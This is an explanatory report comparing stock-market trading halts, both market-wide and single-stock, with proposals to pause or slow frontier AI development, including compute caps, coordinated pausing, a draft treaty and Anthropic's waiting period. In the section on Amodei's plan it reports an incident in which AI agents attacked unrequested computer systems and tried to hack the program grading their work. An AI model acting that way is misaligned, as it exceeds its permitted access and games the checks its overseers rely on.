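# Market-wide and targeted trading halts as models for pausing frontier AI

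## What is being compared

A trading halt is a temporary stop to buying and selling on a stock exchange. A single-stock halt covers one company's shares while the rest of the market stays open. A market-wide halt, also called a market-wide circuit breaker, stops all trading in a country's stocks at once. American exchanges adopted market-wide halts in 1988, the year after the Black Monday crash, and most other major markets later followed, as Vereckey recounts in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*.

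Proposals to pause frontier AI are also either uniform or targeted. Frontier AI means models at or near the highest capability yet reached. A few companies train them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A uniform pause would apply to all frontier developers at once. A targeted restriction would stop or limit one developer, model or country while the others carried on. Exchanges have decades of experience with both kinds of stop, while AI policymakers have very little with either. The question is when it is better to stop everyone than to stop one actor, and how much of what exchanges have learned applies to AI.

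### How a share price forms, and why an exchange might stop it

A share's price is the price of the latest trade. Suppose the three best offers to buy a company's shares are for 1,000 shares each, at $99.90, $99.50 and $98.00. Someone who needs cash now sells 3,000 shares at once. The exchange matches the order against all three offers, so the last 1,000 shares sell at $98.00. The price is now nearly 2% below the $99.90 offer, even though nobody has learned anything new about the company.

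Liquidity is how easily people can trade without moving the price like this. Traders often measure it by the gap between the best buying and selling quotes, which is 20 cents in the example. Volatility is how widely a price swings over a period. It rises as liquidity falls, because when buyers withdraw their offers, the gap widens and an order of the same size pushes the price further. The matching process itself does not check whether a price is sensible. James Angel, a professor at Georgetown, warns in IFLR's *PRIMER*, a guide to US circuit breakers from the first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic, that an order to sell at a penny might go through at a penny.

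A large fall in share prices can cause more selling, since some traders sell simply because others are. According to *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a US government guide for investors, exchanges halt the whole market when a fall is so severe that it "may exhaust market liquidity". Halts are also meant to give traders time to think. The MIT finance professor Hui Chen told Vereckey that after Black Monday, when the Dow Jones index lost more than 20%, regulators concluded that in a repeat they would want people to gather information before trading again.

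Trading in a single stock can also stop for more ordinary reasons. An exchange may delay a stock's opening when overnight news has left far more buy orders than sell orders, or the reverse, according to *Trading Halts*, a guide from FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, may suspend trading in a stock when investors lack current or accurate information about the company, according to its *Investor Bulletin Trading Suspensions*.

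A halt also has drawbacks, even when it works. Shareholders cannot sell during it, whatever news arrives, so fewer people want to be holding shares when it begins. In a mathematical model by Chen and three colleagues, the price has to fall far enough beforehand to attract buyers who will take that risk. A halt also stops people who are selling because they need the cash rather than because they are panicking.

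### How a frontier model is made, and what a pause could stop

Once the data is ready, the developer starts with pretraining, feeding the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio so that it picks up the patterns in them. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of the field. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but needs more work before it is much use.

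Developers then train the model further, in a stage called post-training. Much of this is reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the model for good outputs and penalises bad ones. People may rate the outputs, or a program may check them when they are mathematics or code. Developers alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specifications.

Then the company starts using the model internally, often before any customer has seen it. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, list the privileged jobs that models do inside their developers: AI research, engineering, generating training data, evaluating other models, and maintaining core infrastructure. OpenAI's researchers used the company's coding agent, Codex, to monitor and debug the training run for new Codex releases. Anthropic's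 staff used its Mythos model widely during the later stages of that model's own development. If models do enough of the work of building more capable successors, which then do the same, the result is recursive self-improvement. This possibility is the reason for most of the recent calls to slow down. Outsiders see little of this internal use. California's SB 53 requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their risk assessments for internal use, but Charnock and colleagues point out that it does not specify what they should disclose about the models involved.

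Release comes last. Most customers reach a model through its developer's servers, so the developer can cut off their access. Some developers instead publish the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, for anyone to download, and nobody can recall those copies.

A pause could target any of these steps. Pretraining is probably the easiest to police because it needs so many chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would block training runs above a set amount of compute, the total calculation that goes into training. Such a cap would slow progress without stopping it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) points out that better data and algorithms would keep improving models even if the cap were below the compute that developers commonly use now. Post-training needs less compute than pretraining, so a rule about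 very large runs could miss it altogether. To stop internal use, someone has to monitor what a company does with a model on its own machines.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that a halt has to come before anyone trains a dangerous model. Once such a model exists, governments would have to control both the training and the running of models, which requires more invasive measures.

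### Pause, slowdown, block on release

People use the word "pause" for several different things. In the strict sense, a pause completely stops a step in AI development for a time. A slowdown lets the work continue more slowly. A block on release keeps a finished model from the public, though its developer may still use it internally.

Anthropic took measures of each kind in the autumn of 2026. It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It adopted a fixed waiting period during which it will not use a new frontier model for research aimed at improving later ones. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company also held back the general release of new frontier models until its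 classifiers, the software that detects misuse, improve.

Anthropic's chief executive still rejects a pause on AI development as a whole. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes companies can build it safely. He wants the industry to slow down enough to make that possible.

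Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks that slowing down is not enough. In the autumn he compared Amodei's plan to a driver in thick fog who knows the Grand Canyon is nearby and slows from 90 km/h to 50 when he needs to stop. After reading that Anthropic's waiting period would last 14 days, Häggström changed the 50 to 85.

If recursive self-improvement runs through six generations of models, as Häggström assumes, a 14-day wait at each generation adds at most 84 days in total. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends would add 360 to 540. These totals are upper limits because people and older models keep working during the wait. Such a delay is useful if safety teams need a few more weeks with each model. If the danger is a threshold that nobody can locate, slowing down helps only if someone locates it before it is reached.

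### Who stops, and who decides

This report classifies trading halts and AI pauses by whether they cover everyone or one actor, and by whether a fixed rule or someone's judgment triggers them.

| | Fixed rule | Someone's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| **Everyone** | *Trading:* a market-wide circuit breaker. *AI:* a worldwide block on training runs above a compute threshold | *Trading:* the closure of US stock markets after 11 September 2001. *AI:* a pause agreed between the United States and China |
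| **One actor** | *Trading:* an automatic halt in a stock whose price moves too far too fast. *AI:* Anthropic's 14-day waiting period | *Trading:* an SEC suspension of one stock. *AI:* Anthropic's postponement of pretraining |

The market-wide breaker trips automatically when the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 7% below its previous close. The closure after the September 11 attacks, by contrast, required a decision. The 1988 text of *Section 12(k) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934* allows other discretionary halts. It lets the SEC suspend trading in one security for up to 10 business days, or all trading for up to 90 days if the President does not disapprove.

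The AI examples fit less neatly. The agreed pause in the table is Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. As *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) summarises it, the two governments reach an agreement in 2029, pause frontier development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Signing the agreement is a matter of judgement. A pause that begins at a given level of capability looks more like a fixed rule, but somebody must still judge when models have reached that level.

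The bottom row has a bigger mismatch. The SEC can suspend trading in a stock without the company's consent, whereas Anthropic imposed both of its measures on itself and could drop them. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models is a closer parallel to the SEC's power.

### Where markets and AI development differ

The most obvious difference is duration. The 7% breaker stops trading for 15 minutes, while Plan A's pause would last five years, about 175,000 times as long. Very little changes in 15 minutes apart from what people know, but over five years factories would keep making chips and researchers would keep having ideas. *Agreements Have a Clock* works through one consequence of this. Compute keeps growing even while both sides comply, so a country that secretly broke the agreement would need less and less time to reach the frozen frontier.

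A market-wide halt is also backed by one country's law, and that country's stock and futures exchanges stop together. No comparable authority exists for AI. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, every state able to host frontier development would probably have to sign an agreement. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the companies had no agreed standard for "paced" development and no settled way to check one another. President Trump had shown no interest in the idea, and China's foreign ministry had dismissed it as fearmongering. Singer thought that Beijing might change its mind once Chinese companies saw more evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models.

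Frontier AI has no agreed measure comparable to the S&P 500, which everyone can look up and whose value nobody disputes. The index is an imperfect guide to trouble, and Chen would have regulators also look for direct signs of disorderly trading. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model can compress text after pretraining alone. In response, Kaplan (2026) published the loss curve of Anthropic's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and named three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. By definition, pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems.

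Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests other measures: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how a company divides its compute. These describe a company's speed and oversight, which are not quite the same as how dangerous its models are. Testing the models directly is also difficult. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for the testing organisation METR that the capabilities most relevant to speeding up AI research are becoming harder to measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that results in controlled tests do not reliably predict how a system will perform in real use.

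Finally, mistakes have different consequences in markets and in AI. An exchange can halt trading when there is no danger (a false trigger) or fail to halt it when there is (a missed trigger). Either way people lose money, sometimes a great deal of it, but a recovery in prices or compensation can make up for most of those losses. In AI, the harm from a missed trigger could be permanent. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* bases its case for a pause on "catastrophic and irreversible harms". That is a reason to set an AI trigger to go off earlier than an exchange would, but false triggers would still do harm. Amodei went into AI because he thought it would speed up the search for treatments for major diseases. If he is right, a needless pause would delay those treatments, and some of the resulting harm would be irreversible too.

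## How trading halts work for a whole market and for one stock

### The market-wide rule

All American stock exchanges follow the same rule for a market-wide halt, which is Rule 7.12 at the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE). The rule has three levels, triggered when the S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% below the previous day's close. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022) made the rule permanent after a ten-year pilot. NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) lists the rule's levels and times.

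Suppose the index closed at 6,000 yesterday. Today's three levels are 5,580, 5,220 and 4,800. If the index falls to 5,580 at 11:00 a.m., all trading in shares stops for at least 15 minutes. If it slides to 5,400 after trading reopens, trading continues, because each of the first two levels can stop trading only once a day. Trading stops for another 15 minutes at 5,220, and until the next day at 4,800.

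From 3:25 p.m., 35 minutes before the close, only the 20% level still applies. A 15-minute halt that late would leave little time to reopen, and NYSE runs no reopening auctions after 3:50. The exchanges reset the levels each morning from the previous day's close, so the rule doesn't limit how far the market can fall over several days. After a close of 4,800, for example, the first level is 4,464. The rule also applies only to falls, and on 13 March 2020 the S&P 500 closed up 9.3% with no market-wide halt.

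The publisher of the index recalculates it every second. A central data processor compares each value with the day's three levels and alerts the exchanges when the index crosses one. Each exchange then halts trading in the stocks it lists, and the other exchanges that trade those stocks do the same.

The index can lag behind the market, as it did on 9 March 2020. Until a stock has its first trade of the day, the index uses the previous day's closing price for it. Many NYSE stocks open late because people there help set the opening price. Connault (2020), writing for the exchange IEX, estimated that up-to-date prices would have triggered the halt at 9:30:01, one second after the market opened. The official index did not cross the threshold until 9:34:13.

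### Why stocks, options and futures stop together

Investors can bet on share prices without trading shares. An S&P 500 future is a contract whose value follows the index, and an option gives its holder the right to buy or sell something at a fixed price. If only the shares stopped trading, investors who wanted to sell could sell futures instead. Price falls also spread from one market to the other. When futures become cheap compared with the shares, traders buy the futures and sell the shares to profit from the difference, which pushes share prices down.

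Stocks and index futures fell together in October 1987. The presidential task force that investigated the crash, led by Nicholas Brady, concluded that stocks, index futures and options were in effect a single market. It also pointed out that trading had broken down in places even without planned halts, as buyers disappeared and systems failed. Its report, quoted in *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), argued that exchanges should plan coordinated halts in advance rather than rely on "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure".

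Options exchanges now have rules that require them to halt whenever the stock exchanges do. When a halt looks likely, NYSE opens a conference line to the other exchanges, the regulators and the clearing houses. Staff at CME, the Chicago futures exchange, halt index futures by hand once they hear on that line that the S&P 500 has fallen far enough to trigger a halt.

The market-wide halts in March 2020 worked fairly well, according to the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (MWCB) Working Group, which the exchanges and FINRA set up at the SEC's request. Trading stopped in more than 9,000 stocks and about 900,000 series of options. Futures trading stopped about a minute late, and some 4,400 contracts traded during the delay. Options exchanges had to cancel about 5,000 trades that arrived after the halts began.

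The two markets also had different limits. Index futures could fall only 5% overnight before hitting a floor, and they hit it before three of the four halts that month. CME widened the overnight limit to 7% in October 2020 to match the first halt threshold for stocks.

### How the thresholds have changed

The exchanges have revised the market-wide rule several times since 1988:

| Year | Index | Falls that stop trading | Length of the stop |
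|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Dow Jones | 250 and 400 points (then 12% and 19%) | 1 hour; 2 hours |
| 1996 | Dow Jones | 250 and 400 points (by then about 4.5% and 7%) | 30 minutes; 1 hour |
| 1997 | Dow Jones | 350 and 550 points (then 5.4% and 8.5%) | 30 minutes; 1 hour |
| 1998 | Dow Jones | 10%, 20% and 30% | Up to 1 hour; up to 2 hours; rest of the day |
| 2012 | S&P 500 | 7%, 13% and 20% | 15 minutes; 15 minutes; rest of the day |

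The early thresholds were fixed numbers of points. As share prices rose, those points became a smaller percentage of the market's value, so the rule unintentionally became stricter. The first market-wide halt, in October 1997, came after a fall of only 4.5%, and the exchanges then switched to percentages. A fixed compute threshold for AI training would instead become looser as algorithms improve.

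The 1998 levels were too high to halt trading during the flash crash of 6 May 2010. The Dow Jones fell about 9% between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., then rebounded within minutes. The fall did not reach the 10% level, which did not apply after 2:30 anyway.

Some individual stocks fell much further than the index. About 14% of securities fell more than 10% below their 2:40 prices, and some traded at a penny. Many of the extreme prices came from stub quotes, which are placeholder bids that dealers had posted far from the market price and never expected to use. When real buyers withdrew, sell orders went through at those bids.

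A market-wide rule is a poor safeguard against this kind of failure. If a company makes up 0.2% of an index and its shares lose all their value, the index falls by only 0.2%. After the crash, the SEC banned stub quotes, and the exchanges introduced automatic halts for single stocks and lowered the thresholds for market-wide halts.

The exchanges introduced the single-stock halts in a hurry. Jarkowski (2023), in *Twenty-Third Amendment to the National Market System Plan*, wrote on their behalf that they had no chance to properly study which limits each fund should have. The first version also halted a stock only after its price had moved too far. In May 2012 the SEC approved a replacement that blocks trades that would move the price too far, first as a pilot and then, from April 2019, permanently.

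### The single-stock rule

The replacement, called limit up-limit down (LULD), gives each stock a price band and forbids trades outside it. The band is centred on a reference price, the average price of trades over the previous five minutes. Under the LULD Plan, the present rule, the band extends 5% either side of the reference price for large companies and heavily traded funds, and 10% for most others. Stocks at $3 or less have wider bands. The 5% bands double in the last 25 minutes of the trading day.

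Shares of a large company with a reference price of $25.00 can trade between $23.75 and $26.25. If many holders want to sell and the best offer drops to $23.75 without attracting enough buyers, the stock enters a limit state, which lasts up to 15 seconds. If buyers take all the shares on offer at $23.75, or the sellers withdraw them, trading continues. If any of those offers remain after 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the stock declares a five-minute pause, which it can extend by another five minutes. The same process applies when the best bid rises to the upper limit of $26.25 without attracting enough sellers.

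Because the band follows recent prices, it catches sudden moves better than large gradual ones. If a stock falls by 1% every minute, with trades spread evenly, the average of the past five minutes stays about 2.5% above the latest price, so the price never reaches the bottom of the band. After half an hour the stock has lost 26% without triggering a pause.

A slow fall can still trigger the market-wide rule, because the rule measures the fall from the previous close. On 18 March 2020 the S&P 500 started dropping at about 10:45 a.m. and reached the 7% level at 12:56 p.m. An AI rule could similarly cap capability or limit how fast it rises. A developer making steady progress would eventually reach the cap but might never exceed the rate limit.

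Overnight trading has a looser version of the rule. American exchanges scheduled it to start on the evening of 6 December 2026 and run from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). The SEC's *Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets price bands that stay fixed all night, based on the official close and the last trade as of 7:45 p.m. The lower limit is 20% below the lower of these two prices, and the upper limit is 20% above the higher. Low-priced stocks get more room because, for any stock that closed at $1 or more, each limit is at least $3 from the price it is based on.

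Trading in a stock does not pause automatically when the price hits an overnight limit, but the exchange that lists the stock can halt it, for example if orders keep arriving outside the band. The halt then lasts for the rest of the night. In the SEC's *Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), the exchanges explain that this lets a new price form when more people are trading. They call the arrangement temporary and intend to replace it with something closer to the daytime rule.

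### How often each kind happens

Between 1988 and the SEC's order of March 2022, market-wide halts happened on only five days. The first was in October 1997, and the other four were in March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread:

| Date in 2020 | Time of the halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
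| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

All four were 7% halts. On 16 March the index came close to the second level, at which trading stops again. The same percentage fall from 6,000 would have taken it to 5,269, 49 points above that level. The MWCB Working Group counted only 16 days since 1962 on which the S&P 500 had fallen 7% or more from the previous close at some point in the day.

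Single-stock pauses are common, averaging 43 per trading day in 2025. The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) counted 10,763 pauses that year, up from 8,787 in 2024, and 97,195 limit states. Only about one in nine limit states led to a pause, because buyers or sellers usually ended the limit state within 15 seconds.

About 65% of the pauses were in smaller companies' ordinary shares priced at $3 or more. The thousand or so large companies together had fewer than one pause a day.

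Single-stock pauses can also follow a market-wide halt. Of the four days in March 2020 with market-wide halts, March 16 had the most single-stock pauses, especially in the half hour after trading resumed. The market-wide halt that day came one second after the opening, before most large stocks had completed their opening auctions. More of the pauses came at the upper price limit than at the lower one, as prices bounced back.

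Findings about single-stock halts deserve more confidence than findings about market-wide halts, because researchers can study thousands of single-stock halts under many different conditions. They have only a handful of market-wide halts to study, and four of those occurred within eight trading days during the same crisis.

### Halts that rest on judgement

Exchanges can also halt trading in a stock when no price limit requires it. The most common reason is pending news. For example, a company about to announce a merger warns the exchange that lists its shares. The exchange can then halt trading until the news is out and investors have had time to read it. The exchange doesn't need anyone else's approval to do this. These halts occur on most trading days and usually last less than an hour, though there is no fixed limit.

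Limit up-limit down leaves some room for judgement too. Sometimes the best bid for a stock is below its band while the best offer is still inside it, so no limit state begins. If trading in the stock looks abnormal, the exchange can then choose whether to declare a pause.

The SEC can suspend trading in a stock for ten days without outside approval. In May 2012 it suspended 379 dormant shell companies in one day. The agency once kept a company's shares suspended for more than a year by issuing one ten-day order after another. In *SEC v. Sloan* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that the SEC could not keep renewing a suspension on the same facts.

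The SEC can order a suspension of the whole market for up to 90 days, but the order takes effect only after the President replies without objecting. Automatic halts don't need approval at the time because the exchanges and the SEC agreed on the thresholds beforehand. The law requires a second decision-maker for an SEC suspension of the whole market because there is no agreed threshold for one.

Even the long closure after the attacks of 11 September 2001 did not depend on this power, because the exchanges themselves decided to close, in consultation with the SEC. They reopened on 17 September after missing four trading days.

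## Proposals to pause or slow every frontier developer

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter. It asked every AI developer to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Elon Musk, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and tens of thousands of others signed it. No developer paused, and the institute wrote in its *Statement* (2026) that the letter "was not heeded".

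Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks this happened because no developer could be confident that the others would follow. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thinks a pause would have achieved little anyway because the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world. He compares studying their risks to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria, but believes that extra time to study today's models would be useful.

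The letter asked for a pause that outsiders could verify, but it did not explain how. Later proposals go into more detail, though some of them ask for much less than a full stop:

| Proposal | Who stops | What stops | What starts it | What ends it | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | All AI developers | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | The letter's request | At least six months passing | Not specified |
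| Coordinated pausing, 2023 | Frontier developers | Work on a model that fails a test, and on similar models | The failed test | Passing a set of safety tests | An auditor or regulator, in the stronger versions |
| Draft treaty, 2025 | Countries that join, led by the United States and China | Large training runs, and research towards superintelligence | The treaty taking effect | Solutions to the main dangers, possibly after decades | Inspectors and intelligence services |
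| Anthropic's conditional offer, June 2026 | Developers near the frontier in several countries | Frontier development | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Amodei's waiting period, November 2026 | Frontier developers under US law | Use of a new model to improve later ones | A significantly more capable model | 60 to 90 days, or longer if an agency decides | Evaluators inside each company, and an agency |
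| AI Futures Project's plan, December 2026 | American developers, then Chinese ones by agreement | AI research and development | A decision to pause as soon as possible | A deal on slower development, or failed talks | Depends on the deal |

### When one model fails a test

*Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed that when one developer's model fails a test, other companies should stop work too.

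Suppose a developer tests a partly trained model and finds that it can help people design new biological weapons. The developer stops training that model and stops training or releasing similar ones. It also restricts customers' access to similar models already on the market and holds back related research papers. Other developers hear about the failed test from the first developer, an auditor or a regulator, and do the same with their own similar models. The first developer then isolates the model, works out why it failed and tries to make it safer. Work resumes once the models pass safety tests, which may be harder than the original ones.

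Pausing other developers because one developer's model proved dangerous is like halting every bank's shares because one bank's shares collapsed. Bad news about one bank may have nothing to do with the others, but AI developers train similar models by similar methods, so a dangerous ability in one model may soon appear in others. Alaga and Schuett suggest deciding which models are similar enough to pause by comparing their design, size, training data and compute, but they leave the definition of similarity open. A narrow definition would stop a few projects, while a broad one would amount to a uniform pause.

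They also leave open how dangerous a model must be to fail. They want a high bar because a pause is disruptive, but not so high that a dangerous model passes. They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities, though it is harder to agree on which capabilities are sufficiently dangerous.

The scheme could rely on public pressure, a contract between developers, a shared auditor or a law. Public pressure is the easiest to arrange, but developers can also ignore it most easily. A contract could include fines, but a company might pay the fine and carry on. Alaga and Schuett find the shared auditor especially promising. It would run the same tests on everyone's models, warn the other developers when a model failed, and decide when work could resume. Developers may not want to give one organisation so much power.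 If they each hired their own auditor instead, a company that was behind might try to trigger a pause so that it could catch up.

### A treaty that caps training

In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that development would be safe and the public strongly supported it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* shows what such a ban might look like as a treaty. Its four authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superintelligence could cause human extinction.

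The treaty would limit the number of operations in a training run, whether or not any model had failed a test. Developers would need no permission for runs below 10²² operations, but they would need approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The treaty would ban larger runs. Further training of an existing model could use at most 10²³ operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the limit for a new model. People could keep using existing models.

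To get approval, a developer must let inspectors see its code and data. Both the United States and China must then approve the run in writing, through inspectors working at the data centre. The inspectors also check that the developer uses only techniques on an approved list. If the model shows worrying abilities during training, the treaty's technical body can halt that run or a whole class of runs. The treaty therefore combines a uniform limit with the power to order targeted halts.

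Groups of chips with the computing power of up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips would go unmonitored. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second at full speed. At that rate, they would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴.

Better algorithms would shorten those two years. The MIRI researchers cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of capability fall by a factor of three each year. After two years at that rate, a developer could match a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today with a ninth as many, which the same 16 chips could perform in about 81 days. For this reason the treaty also restricts research that would make general AI models more capable.

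The same trend makes delay harmful. By December 2026, 10²⁴ operations would achieve roughly what 3 × 10²⁴ achieved in November 2025, when the researchers published their draft. They believed the limits would have been enough in November 2025, but warned that newer methods could make the limits less effective. They acknowledged that governments were not yet willing to sign.

Major decisions under the treaty require both the United States and China to agree. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can change a limit immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both governments approve it. The SEC's suspensions of single stocks also expire after a fixed time, so someone has to review the case again.

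The treaty's restrictions have no fixed end date. The MIRI researchers suggest that governments lift them only after years of success in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short, so they plan for one that could last decades.

### Anthropic's offer and the employees' letter

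In June 2026 Anthropic said it would probably slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so too, in a way that everyone could verify. The statement appears in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, in which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark describe how the company's models were speeding up its own research.

Pausing every frontier developer would require several well-funded developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions. Each would need proof that the others had stopped. Favaro and Clark say that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who settles disputes, but they do not propose answers. They write that Anthropic could pause alone immediately, but that this would mainly change which company led.

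Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that the call came days after Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock-market listing at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. Anthropic's offer to pause committed it to nothing until somebody built a way to verify a pause.

The next month, employees of the leading companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatories by 28 July, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

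The signatories asked for less than those of the 2023 letter. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026). They did not promise to stop anything, but asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

### Amodei's plan to slow down

By September Amodei wanted the industry to start slowing down. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. He was also alarmed by an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet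 with a network of hijacked computers.

He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company with roughly the same access as its staff. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

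Amodei's November essay turned much of this into an outline for American legislation. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the outline's main provisions. Companies would have to assess a new frontier model's risks when they began training it and again when they began using it internally. Government agencies or organisations they license would also test the models. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had already recommended that developers engage at least one independent evaluator.

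The government could also block the training, internal use or release of any model that posed "an unacceptable risk to the public". Amodei wants a well-defined procedure for this, to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. The law would cover every frontier developer, but each order would stop a particular model, much as the SEC can suspend trading in any stock but usually suspends one at a time. Lifland supports the power but expects disputes over how to use it, because the science of assessing AI risk is so immature.

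The waiting period would slow every developer. If a company finished a significantly more capable model on 1 March, a 60-day wait would prevent it from using that model to improve later frontier models until 30 April. Its researchers could keep using the previous model in the meantime, and evaluators would have two months to examine the new one. The wait alone would not stop the company from selling the new model. Under Amodei's proposal, a government agency could substantially extend the initial wait of 60 to 90 days.

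In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) quote Amodei's description of the wait as "a control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the chain reaction. They expect the wait to delay ASI modestly, because the previous model is only slightly weaker than the new one.

A trading halt begins when prices show signs of trouble, while the waiting period would begin after every big advance, so nobody would have to detect a danger first. But somebody would have to decide which advances were big enough, and a company that made many small improvements could argue that none of them was significant. Lifland's estimates of the delay assume that the wait applies to every small improvement, which he calls generous.

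### Pausing first and negotiating afterwards

Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, welcomes the waiting period but thinks Amodei's plan is far too weak. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown with China. The deal could follow the AI Futures Project's Plan A or the MIRI treaty. If the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race, American developers would start again, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead.

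The main disagreement is over how long it will take to learn to build superintelligence safely. Amodei believes even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. In 2025 MIRI researchers estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Both periods are longer than that, so on these estimates China would have to join the pause.

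Even Amodei's year or two is longer than six months. He wants to keep restricting chip exports to China, which could lengthen the lead, and also wants the US and Chinese governments to cooperate on safety. So far the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

Pausing before a deal would weaken the American position in the talks, because the American lead would shrink every month and China could gain by stalling. But Chinese officials have little reason to believe American warnings while American companies are racing ahead. A pause would make the warnings more convincing because the United States would be giving something up. Lifland's plan to restart if the talks fail would limit the damage, but only if American officials could tell slow negotiations from insincere ones.

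### How to check that everyone has stopped

Exchanges can easily check whether a trading halt has worked by counting any trades made during it. Nobody keeps comparable records for AI training. Favaro and Clark write that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that a developer who secretly continued training during a pause could take the lead. The Council on Foreign Relations describes their proposal as "an extremely complex process of AI arms control".

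Verification would probably start with chips, because few companies can make them. Under the MIRI treaty, governments would track new chips from the factory onwards. This would need Taiwan's cooperation, since the leading manufacturer, TSMC, is based there. Finding chips that companies already own is harder. Governments would combine sales records, compulsory reports, electricity use, surprise inspections and tips from whistleblowers. The MIRI researchers do not think voluntary declarations would be enough, because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips.

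Inspectors would also have to find out what the chips were doing, because the treaty allows people to run existing models but bans large training runs. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might eventually distinguish the two, but the technology is at an early stage. Owners could get round some versions by not updating the chips' software. Until better devices exist, inspectors would need continuous physical access to data centres, where they might learn commercial or military secrets.

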